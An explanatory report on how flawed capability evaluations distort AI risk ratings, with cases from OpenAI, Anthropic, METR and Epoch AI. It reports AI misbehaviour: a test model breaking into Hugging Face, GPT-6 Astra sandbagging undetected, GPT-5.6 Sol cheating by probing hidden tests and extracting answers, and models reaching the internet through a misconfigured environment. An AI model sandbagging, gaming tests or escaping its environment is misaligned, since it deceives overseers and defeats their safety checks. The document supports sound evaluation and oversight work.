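# Flawed capability evaluations and the revision of an AI model's risk rating after release

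## How test results become a risk rating

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. These tests are called capability evaluations. The company uses the results and other evidence to give the model a risk rating in each area. The rating determines which safeguards the model is released with, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access. The company publishes the tests, the rating and the reasons for it in a system card, a report that accompanies the model.

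Some of these tests turn out to be faulty, and the fault may be discovered only after the model is in use. For example, a task may have had no solution, a study may have had too few participants, or the grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success) may have rejected correct answers. The company then has to determine whether the rating is still correct. A rating that is too low leaves dangerous help available to people who should not have it, while one that is too high burdens legitimate users unnecessarily.

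Developers sometimes underestimate a model's capabilities. In July 2026, an unreleased model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs, however, adds roughly 20% in computing overhead.

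### From a harm scenario to a threshold

A rating starts with a scenario of harm, before anyone writes a test. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on which OpenAI bases its ratings, uses "severe harm" to mean that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In one biological scenario, a terrorist group without state backing makes and uses a known agent.

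OpenAI turns that scenario into a threshold, which describes the ability a model would need to make the harm markedly more likely. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give "novices", people with only a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI compares this help with what the tools available in 2021 offered, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not reach High.

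OpenAI uses two capability levels, High for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented new ones. It dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they had no practical role in its decisions.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningful help that enables novices to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the making of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
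| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |

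Anthropic and Google DeepMind set comparable thresholds under other names. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no measures against it. OpenAI uses "Critical" only for the upper of its two levels, while Google DeepMind uses the word for all of its levels.

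### From scores to a decision

Nobody can run the harm scenario itself, so testers use measurable stand-ins. The closest to the High threshold in biology would be an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Far more often, testers question the model alone, for example about why a laboratory procedure failed. Construct validity is how well such a stand-in measures the ability it stands for. It can be low, because a model that correctly explains a failed procedure in writing may still be unable to help a novice produce a working pathogen.

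OpenAI divides its tests into automated "scalable evaluations" and slower "deep dives". Each automated test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance to signal that the model may have reached the capability level. Deep dives use experts, outside assessors or laboratory studies to check how well the automated scores reflect the model's capabilities.

In both cases the testers have to bring out the model's best performance, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. This is called elicitation. OpenAI uses the strongest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions). Strictly speaking, a result applies only to the checkpoint, or saved version of the model's weights, that the testers used. A company may serve several checkpoints under one product name.

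A Capabilities Report presents the results to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. It does not use a formula to turn scores into a conclusion. OpenAI calls the determination a "holistic judgment" and considers the soundness of the test methods as part of the evidence. A faulty test can therefore distort a rating both through its score and through the group's trust in it.

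The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may act without the group, whose members the leadership appoints. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Under the 2025 text, the group reviews every deployment in scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is looser, stating that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. OpenAI (2026) still called the 2025 text the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but by August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin reported.

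The risk rating determines which safeguards a model needs. A model rated High needs protections against theft of its weights. If the rating is for biology or cybersecurity, the model also needs protections against misuse in place before release. OpenAI may argue that these are sufficient because users cannot get dangerous help from the model, because monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or because only trustworthy people have access. A model rated Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

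### Showing a capability and ruling it out

One valid success can show that a model has an ability. For example, a model can break into a hardened system if it has done so on its own and the testers have confirmed that it did not look up the answer or exploit a mistake in the set-up. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it a poor harness, too little time or an impossible task. A failure suggests that the model lacks the ability only to the extent that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

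A model that fails every trial of a test may still be able to do the task. In one of the cyber tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), models had to attack the simulated network of a small online retailer. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each configuration, and no model completed the attack unaided. If a model's true chance of success per attempt is *p*, its chance of failing 30 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^30, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 0.095. So 30 failures are compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a model that succeeds nearly one time in ten. An attacker who could try twelve times with such a model would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation accounts only for chance, and a better harness could raise *p* itself.

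For this reason OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra could do so without detection in adversarial tests. It adds that such findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that Astra can hide an ability, not that it does. They still weaken any argument based only on a low score.

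On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

The evidence had changed. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might already have seen the answers, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and while working on it Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, Astra also took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's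 account. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that was unknown, so these successes are hard to explain by contamination. The rating still required some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and the published examples cover only a few.

### The precautionary rating of ChatGPT agent

When a company cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it may apply the higher rating as a precautionary rating. OpenAI did this on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which combined a tool that reads and synthesises many web sources, a tool that operates a browser, and a terminal for running code. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry but said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

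The scores were mixed. On 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the other models but below 42%, the median score among 19 PhD scientists. On questions about tacit knowledge, which people gain only by doing the work, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%), but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.

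Outside testers found more cause for concern. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. It scored below o3 on two other SecureBio tests, but the product had apparently changed during that testing and begun to answer after one short step of reasoning, instead of searching and running code at length as it had before. Those low scores are therefore weak evidence of what the agent could do when it worked as designed.

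OpenAI also had seven experts each spend three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. These assessments were opinions, and the biology tests in the system card do not include an uplift trial, the kind of test that would have come closest to the wording of the threshold.

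OpenAI said it gave the rating because small steps had accumulated. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and a series of seemingly minor gains can move a model past the threshold without any one test showing when it crossed. This argument is reasonable, but because the rating never rested on proof, it is unclear which result would be enough to lower it.

Readers easily miss the distinction. Fortune (2025) wrote that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That is the definition of High, and OpenAI had declined to say that the model met it. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, described the rating correctly and praised it as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. OpenAI used the same precautionary wording for GPT-5.

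In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that the limitations of its models had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. With ChatGPT agent, it no longer relied on that claim in biology and instead based its case for release on the safeguards.

### What a rating depends on

A risk rating depends on the model, the test, the threshold, the safeguards, and the circumstances of use. A change in any of these can change the rating.

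Further training can give a model abilities that the tested checkpoint lacked. A company can also change the threshold without changing the model, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it removed persuasion from its framework. Circumstances affect what people can get out of a model. OpenAI says that enabling fine-tuning (further training by customers), releasing the weights or adding significant features can make an earlier assessment inapplicable. At OpenAI, safeguards reduce the remaining risk, which makes a model easier to release, but they do not lower its capability level. The company could therefore release Astra while rating it Critical. Under a scheme that rated risk after safeguards, better safeguards could lower the rating itself.

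Score changes caused by a change in the test are the easiest to misread. Before it assessed ChatGPT agent, OpenAI replaced much of its set of capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. Models scored roughly 30 to 50% lower on the new set, so OpenAI also ran two older models, o3 and o4-mini, on it. Older models rerun in this way are called anchor models. Because they haven't changed, the drop in their scores shows how much harder the test has become. Without them, anyone comparing the agent's results with those in earlier system cards would have seen an apparent loss of skill that was due to the harder test.

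Correcting a test changes what people know about a model without changing what the model can do. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the laboratory-protocol questions, just above the median scientist's 42%. After the company did more to remove contaminated results, o3 scored below that median.

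## Checking the tasks and the test environment

When OpenAI removed contaminated answers from its laboratory-protocol test, o3's score fell. Many other faults make a model look weaker than it is. Reviewers of a suspect test need to know whether the fault raises or lowers the score, because that determines whether the risk rating is more likely to be too high or too low.

### Tasks that stand in poorly for the harm

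A test can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading an AI evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In one example from cell biology, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, based on a laboratory test showing that treated cells contain less of it. The test supports the claim that there is less of the protein, but it doesn't show whether the cells make less or break it down faster.

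The same gap exists between a written biology test and the High threshold. A high score shows that a model could help a novice make a pathogen only if the novice would ask the right questions, understand the answers and have the manual skill to act on them. The test overstates the model's danger if novices mostly fail for lack of manual skill, and understates it if the test leaves out a stage where the model would help, such as planning the work.

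AI researchers often don't check whether a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, measures the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability they wanted to measure, chose tasks for it and scored the results. Many benchmarks dealt with abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definitions are vague or disputed. They recommend defining the ability first, then testing only that ability. If a model gives the right answer but loses the mark for using the wrong output format, the benchmark is also testing whether the model can follow formatting instructions. The review is good evidence that researchers justify their benchmarks poorly, but it cannot show how inaccurate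 any particular score is.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail and ignore how severe a failure would be. It also warns that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Similarly, a rise in a capability score from 40% to 60% on protocol questions does not show how many more people could now carry out an attack.

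Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests that someone built. The post offers advice on designing, running and reporting tests of a model's propensity to cause harm, which it distinguishes from tests of specific capabilities. The distinction matters for ratings because the same answer can count differently in the two kinds of test. A model that refuses a question about a pathogen may pass a safety test, but the refusal gives a capability tester no information about what the model knows.

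In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that the post also warns against relying on refusal rates alone. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well but fail a person in crisis. Ryan reports that Anthropic wants measurement specialists and subject experts to design tests together, and developers to define what they are measuring before they test. Defining it first makes it harder to change the definition later to suit the result.

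A task that was once a good proxy for a harm can also become too easy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning that it scored too high for them to measure further gains. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. A saturated test gives the same result for a model just above the top of its scale and one far above it, although saturation does not make the score false.

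A reviewer can find tasks that are poor stand-ins by writing out the harm scenario step by step, noting which steps each task covers, and asking subject experts whether failing the task would stop someone from causing the harm. Disagreement between kinds of evidence is another sign of a poor stand-in. For example, ChatGPT agent's scores on tacit knowledge contrasted with the more cautious opinions of the experts who worked with it. Outside readers often cannot make this check because, as *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues, companies usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, should indicate safety.

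### Faulty problems and wrong reference answers

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs it. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review.

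The corrected version came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the counts:

| Part of the benchmark | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

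Errors were about as common in the easier tiers as in Tier 4, the hardest. However, 14% of Tier 4 problems were removed, compared with less than 2% in the easier tiers.

A wrong reference answer usually makes a model look less capable, because a correct solution counts as a failure. If a share *f* of the problems have this fault and the model solves a share *s* of all problems, its measured score is about (1 − *f*) × *s*. If all the FrontierMath errors had worked this way, a perfect solver would have scored no more than 58%, and a model would have had to solve 86% of the problems to score 50%. The real effect was probably smaller, since a correct solution may still have passed on some of the faulty problems.

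The scores moved in the expected direction. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator page that repeats Epoch AI's posts, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version showed a significant increase in mathematical capability. Correcting the problems cannot have made any existing model better at mathematics, so any part of the increase that came from the correction was ability the old version had failed to measure.

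A stable ranking is much more useful for choosing between models than for assigning a risk rating. Every model loses marks on the same bad problems, so the ranking can stay the same while all the scores are too low. A model can then score below an indicative threshold only because the test is faulty.

Wrong answers get into tests because the questions have become hard even for the people who write them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, describes how test builders moved from relying on undergraduates to relying on PhD students and then experts in each field. The experts are sometimes slightly wrong, and models have begun to catch their mistakes. It is therefore worth rechecking any problem that no model solves, or where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference.

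The most direct check is to have a second expert solve the problem without seeing the reference answer. Models can help find problems that may be faulty, as they did for Epoch AI, but people should decide whether they are. The reviewer should also examine some of the problems the model passed. Reviewing only the failures can reveal only faults that lowered the score, so correcting them will always raise the model's score. Cases where a model reproduces a wrong reference answer deserve particular attention, because the model may have made the same mistake as the problem's author or seen the answer before.

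FrontierMath measures mathematics, and most other publicly audited tests also measure general abilities, such as coding or using websites. The 42% figure is therefore not an estimate of the error rate in tests of biological or cyber capability, which have different tasks and authors. Errors still arise and affect scores in the same ways in those tests, and the same checks apply. There is also little reason to assume that biology tests have fewer errors. Questions about laboratory work can have more than one defensible answer, and developers keep many of these questions private, so fewer people can notice a mistake.

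### Problems the model has seen before

Contamination inflates a score, and a developer can overlook it in its own data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, but it had trained on a reshuffled mixture that included the public test set. Anthropic corrected the statement on 24 November 2025 and replaced a chart of public test scores with scores from a semi-private set on which it had not trained. An outsider could hardly have found this error, because only the developer knows what went into the training data.

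A model that can search the web may find a test's answers there. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised a result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, after an improved review flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got 8 of them right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered it almost four times as much, so rerunning suspicious problems is better than simply counting them as failures.

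A developer's access to a benchmark's problems is a warning sign even without evidence that anyone trained on them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and, as Epoch AI discloses, has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. A reviewer could compare an OpenAI model's scores on that subset and on the remaining problems, allowing for differences in difficulty. A much higher score on the subset would suggest contamination.

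New problems, like the recent flaws OpenAI used to retest Astra, provide a stronger check. But they have to be about as hard as the old ones, or a drop in the score will be impossible to interpret.

### Weak elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a result can depend on the harness. The benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments where it has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats models from all companies alike. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

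Both scores are valid. The foundation treats the 62.7% as its like-for-like figure, and it is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The 99.9% is closer to what Astra can do with good support, which is what a risk rating depends on. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a test of cyber capability, a rating based only on the Standard harness would have understated the model's capability by more than a third.

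Limits on time and computing can also lower a model's score. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI makes a model submit an answer after it has used 660,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and ends the attempt at a million. The answer must also run as code within 30 seconds. These limits keep the comparison fair and the cost manageable. But a model that needs two million tokens to solve a problem scores zero on it, even though a well-funded attacker would have no such limit.

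Some tests closer to dangerous behaviour have also suffered from weak elicitation. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, notes that the model was "under-elicited" to a degree that undermined Anthropic's confidence in the result, and that the company had no alternative test. Mowshowitz would assume that future models have the ability. That is cautious but reasonable when the only evidence against an ability comes from a test that the developer does not trust.

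Testers can check elicitation by giving the model more tokens, more attempts or a different harness. If the score keeps rising, they have not yet found the model's limit. A flat score is more reassuring, though people sometimes find better methods only after release. A harness can also make the model look more capable than it is on other tasks, because builders who studied the test tasks may have included help that is useful only for those tasks. Testers can check for this by using the same harness on tasks that its builders have never seen.

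### Safeguards left on

A capability test should measure what a model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards. If the safeguards stay on, the model may refuse tasks it could complete. A model that refuses 30% of the tasks and solves 60% of the others will score 42% if the tester counts refusals as failures. The tester might then conclude that the model is below a 50% threshold. Filters outside the model can cause the same problem, particularly for external testers who use the public product.

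Refusals are often easy to see in the transcripts, the records of what the model did. Anthropic had a model look for refusals or deliberate underperformance in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The sample covered the final version and two partially trained ones. Testers should report refusals separately and repeat the refused tasks with a version of the model that rarely refuses. Leaving refused tasks out of the success rate is not an adequate correction, because they may have been harder or easier than the others.

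Evaluators should leave safeguards on when they are measuring how much risk remains in the product. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers to access the model in a way that matches the risk they are making claims about. For example, it advises against testing a model through its API to learn about a consumer chatbot.

### Faults in the test environment

The test environment includes the tools, files, accounts and network connections that a model has during a test. A missing program or broken connection can make a task impossible, which makes the model look incapable. An environment that is too open can let the model reach the answer in a way the testers did not intend.

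A biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it can be to separate a model's capability from the effects of its tools. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Participants worked on one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model's capability.

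The low feasibility scores may therefore understate what the model could do with working tools. The tools are probably not the only cause, because Anthropic also found that the model made subtle but pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating how novel a minor variation on existing work was. To find out how much the tools mattered, Anthropic would have to fix them and repeat at least part of the exercise. At least part of the SecureBio tests during which ChatGPT agent apparently changed would also have to be repeated to find out how much that change mattered.

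*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) offers a checklist for tests in which a model acts on its own over many steps. Its basic rule is that a model should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A broken environment violates this rule by making a capable model fail, and a shortcut violates it by letting an incapable model succeed. The checklist separately requires that the recorded result correctly show whether the model solved the task.

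The paper found that faults in tasks or scoring can make performance look up to 100% too high or too low in relative terms. CVE-Bench, in which models attack web applications through known flaws, tests something closer to dangerous capability than mathematics. Applying the checklist to it reduced the overestimation of performance by 33%. Anyone reviewing a cyber test should therefore look for faults that make models seem more capable than they are, as well as faults that make them seem less capable.

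Testers can run a known solution to confirm that the task is possible, and a program that does nothing to confirm that it fails. They should reset the environment to the same clean state before each attempt and keep the reference answers where the model cannot reach them. Many failures with the same error message suggest a technical fault. Testers should also check successes, because a model may have found a shortcut.

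Testers should also confirm that the environment is isolated from outside networks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models running without cyber safeguards reached the internet through a misconfigured third-party environment. This kind of fault can cause harm as well as a wrong score.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that this can lead testers to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. OpenAI found that models that often think about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One might expect the opposite if models behave best when they know someone is watching. Models with better test scores still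 tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

That study concerned behaviour, and its result does not transfer directly to capability. A model can hide a skill by sandbagging, but it can't show a skill it lacks unless the test has a shortcut. Evaluation awareness is therefore more likely to lower a model's measured capability than to raise it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, in Anthropic's view, a model might lower its performance on a dangerous-capability test because a person told it to or by its own choice. It might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring, for example. These are possible explanations for a low score, and they do not show that any particular model has acted this way.

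It is also hard to know how common the problem is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI says that newer models are better at noticing odd details in artificial settings, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. A check on an older model is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

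Testers can make the tasks more realistic and compare the model's results with its performance on similar work in real use. An unexplained drop from an earlier checkpoint, or a poor result in one area from a model that does well in closely related ones, is a reason to look further. Testers can also search the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. Mowshowitz doubts that developers can rely on this for long, because it works only if a model that hides its abilities reveals this in text that people can read. The objection is sound, so a transcript without such signs can add some confidence to a low score but can't establish that the model performed as well as it could.

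The table sets out the usual direction of each error, though a particular test may have several at once.

| Error | Usual effect on measured capability | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Task stands in poorly for the harm | Too high or too low, depending on which steps it leaves out | Compare the tasks with each step of the harm scenario, and with expert work or an uplift trial |
| Task has become too easy | Hides further gains | Add harder tasks |
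| Faulty problem or reference answer | Usually too low | Have a second expert solve the problem without seeing the answer; review passes as well as failures |
| Model has seen the problem or can look up the answer | Too high | Use fresh or private problems; block leaks and run the affected problems again |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Increase the budget and attempts, and try another harness |
| Harness built around the test tasks | Too high | Use the harness on tasks its builders have not seen |
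| Safeguards left on | Too low | Count refusals separately and repeat those tasks with a version that rarely refuses |
| Broken tools or environment | Too low | Run a known solution and read the transcripts of failures |
| Environment with a shortcut | Too high | Run a program that does nothing, block access to answers and read the transcripts of successes |
| Model recognises the test | Usually too low | Compare with similar work in real use and investigate unexplained drops |

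## Checking the scoring

A grader can mark a correct answer to a sound task as wrong, and in a table of results that error looks the same as inability. Graders also pass answers that are wrong, copied or obtained by cheating. Scoring errors take less work to fix than faulty tasks, because the developer can often regrade the old answers without running the model again.

### Programs that reject correct solutions

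The best-documented scoring errors come from coding tests, where a program usually grades the answers. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, so these errors can affect a risk rating.

SWE-bench, published in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the code from before the project's developers addressed it, and has to write the change. Hidden tests check that the change works and hasn't broken anything else. The developers wrote many of these tests to check their own solution, so the tests sometimes require details that only that solution has. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

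That screening missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found that at least 59.4% had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one problem covered two bugs beyond the one described.

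The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to check. A model often failed these problems, so they are likely to include a disproportionate share of the overly strict tests. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible, a model working only from the descriptions could score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so at least part of the apparent slowdown may have come from the test.

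Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a parameter from a later release of the software. A test that rejects most correct solutions will still accept one the model remembers from training. Strict tests therefore lower the score of a model that has not seen the answers more than the score of one that has.

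OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate excludes any broken tasks among them. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports auditing the whole set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This range is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lenient.

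If every broken task in SWE-bench Pro rejected correct work, no model could score above about 70%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they must be passing some of the broken tasks. The engineers judged weak tests, which can accept an incomplete fix, to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Dividing a score by 0.7 wouldn't correct it, because some of the errors raise scores.

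### Answer keys and refusals

Tests with written answers have similar problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that a rigid answer key, such as one that accepts only one unit of measurement, can lower a capable model's score, while a lenient key can reward guessing. *ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, reduces the first problem by converting formal answers to a standard form before grading, so that two ways of writing the same molecule count as the same answer.

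Answers in the key can also be plainly wrong, as many were in FrontierMath. Removing every question on which expert checkers disagree makes the marking more reliable but may make the test easier, so the reviewer should report how many questions were removed.

Counting refusals as failures also lowers the score. In the earlier example, where a model refused 30% of the tasks and scored 42%, its success rate without refusals could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which safeguards were active during a test, because a low score can result from either a lack of ability or a safeguard.

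### Successes obtained by cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same runs, depending on how it scored cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

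METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

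| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None published |

Transformer notes that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. That rule is sensible for comparing models because it gives no credit for work a model did not do. But it can understate capability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly.

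Counting the attempts as successes can overstate a model's ability, because extracting an answer does not show that the model could have written the program. It does show some skill at finding weaknesses in software, which is relevant to a cybersecurity rating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about a model at this level, and the upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower end.

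How a developer should score cheating in a safety evaluation depends on the claim it wants to support. To show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer should count cheating as failure, so that the claim rests on real successes. To rule out the threshold, it should treat the cheating attempts as unresolved. If the model would still be below the threshold with all of them counted as successes, the cheating does not affect the conclusion. Otherwise, the developer should close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

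METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. They depend heavily on which attempts METR identified as cheating and how it treated them, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Any cheating METR missed would count as success under all three rules. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might find a different rate.

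METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but the trend is weakest as evidence about a model that departs from it, and safety tests most need to catch such models.

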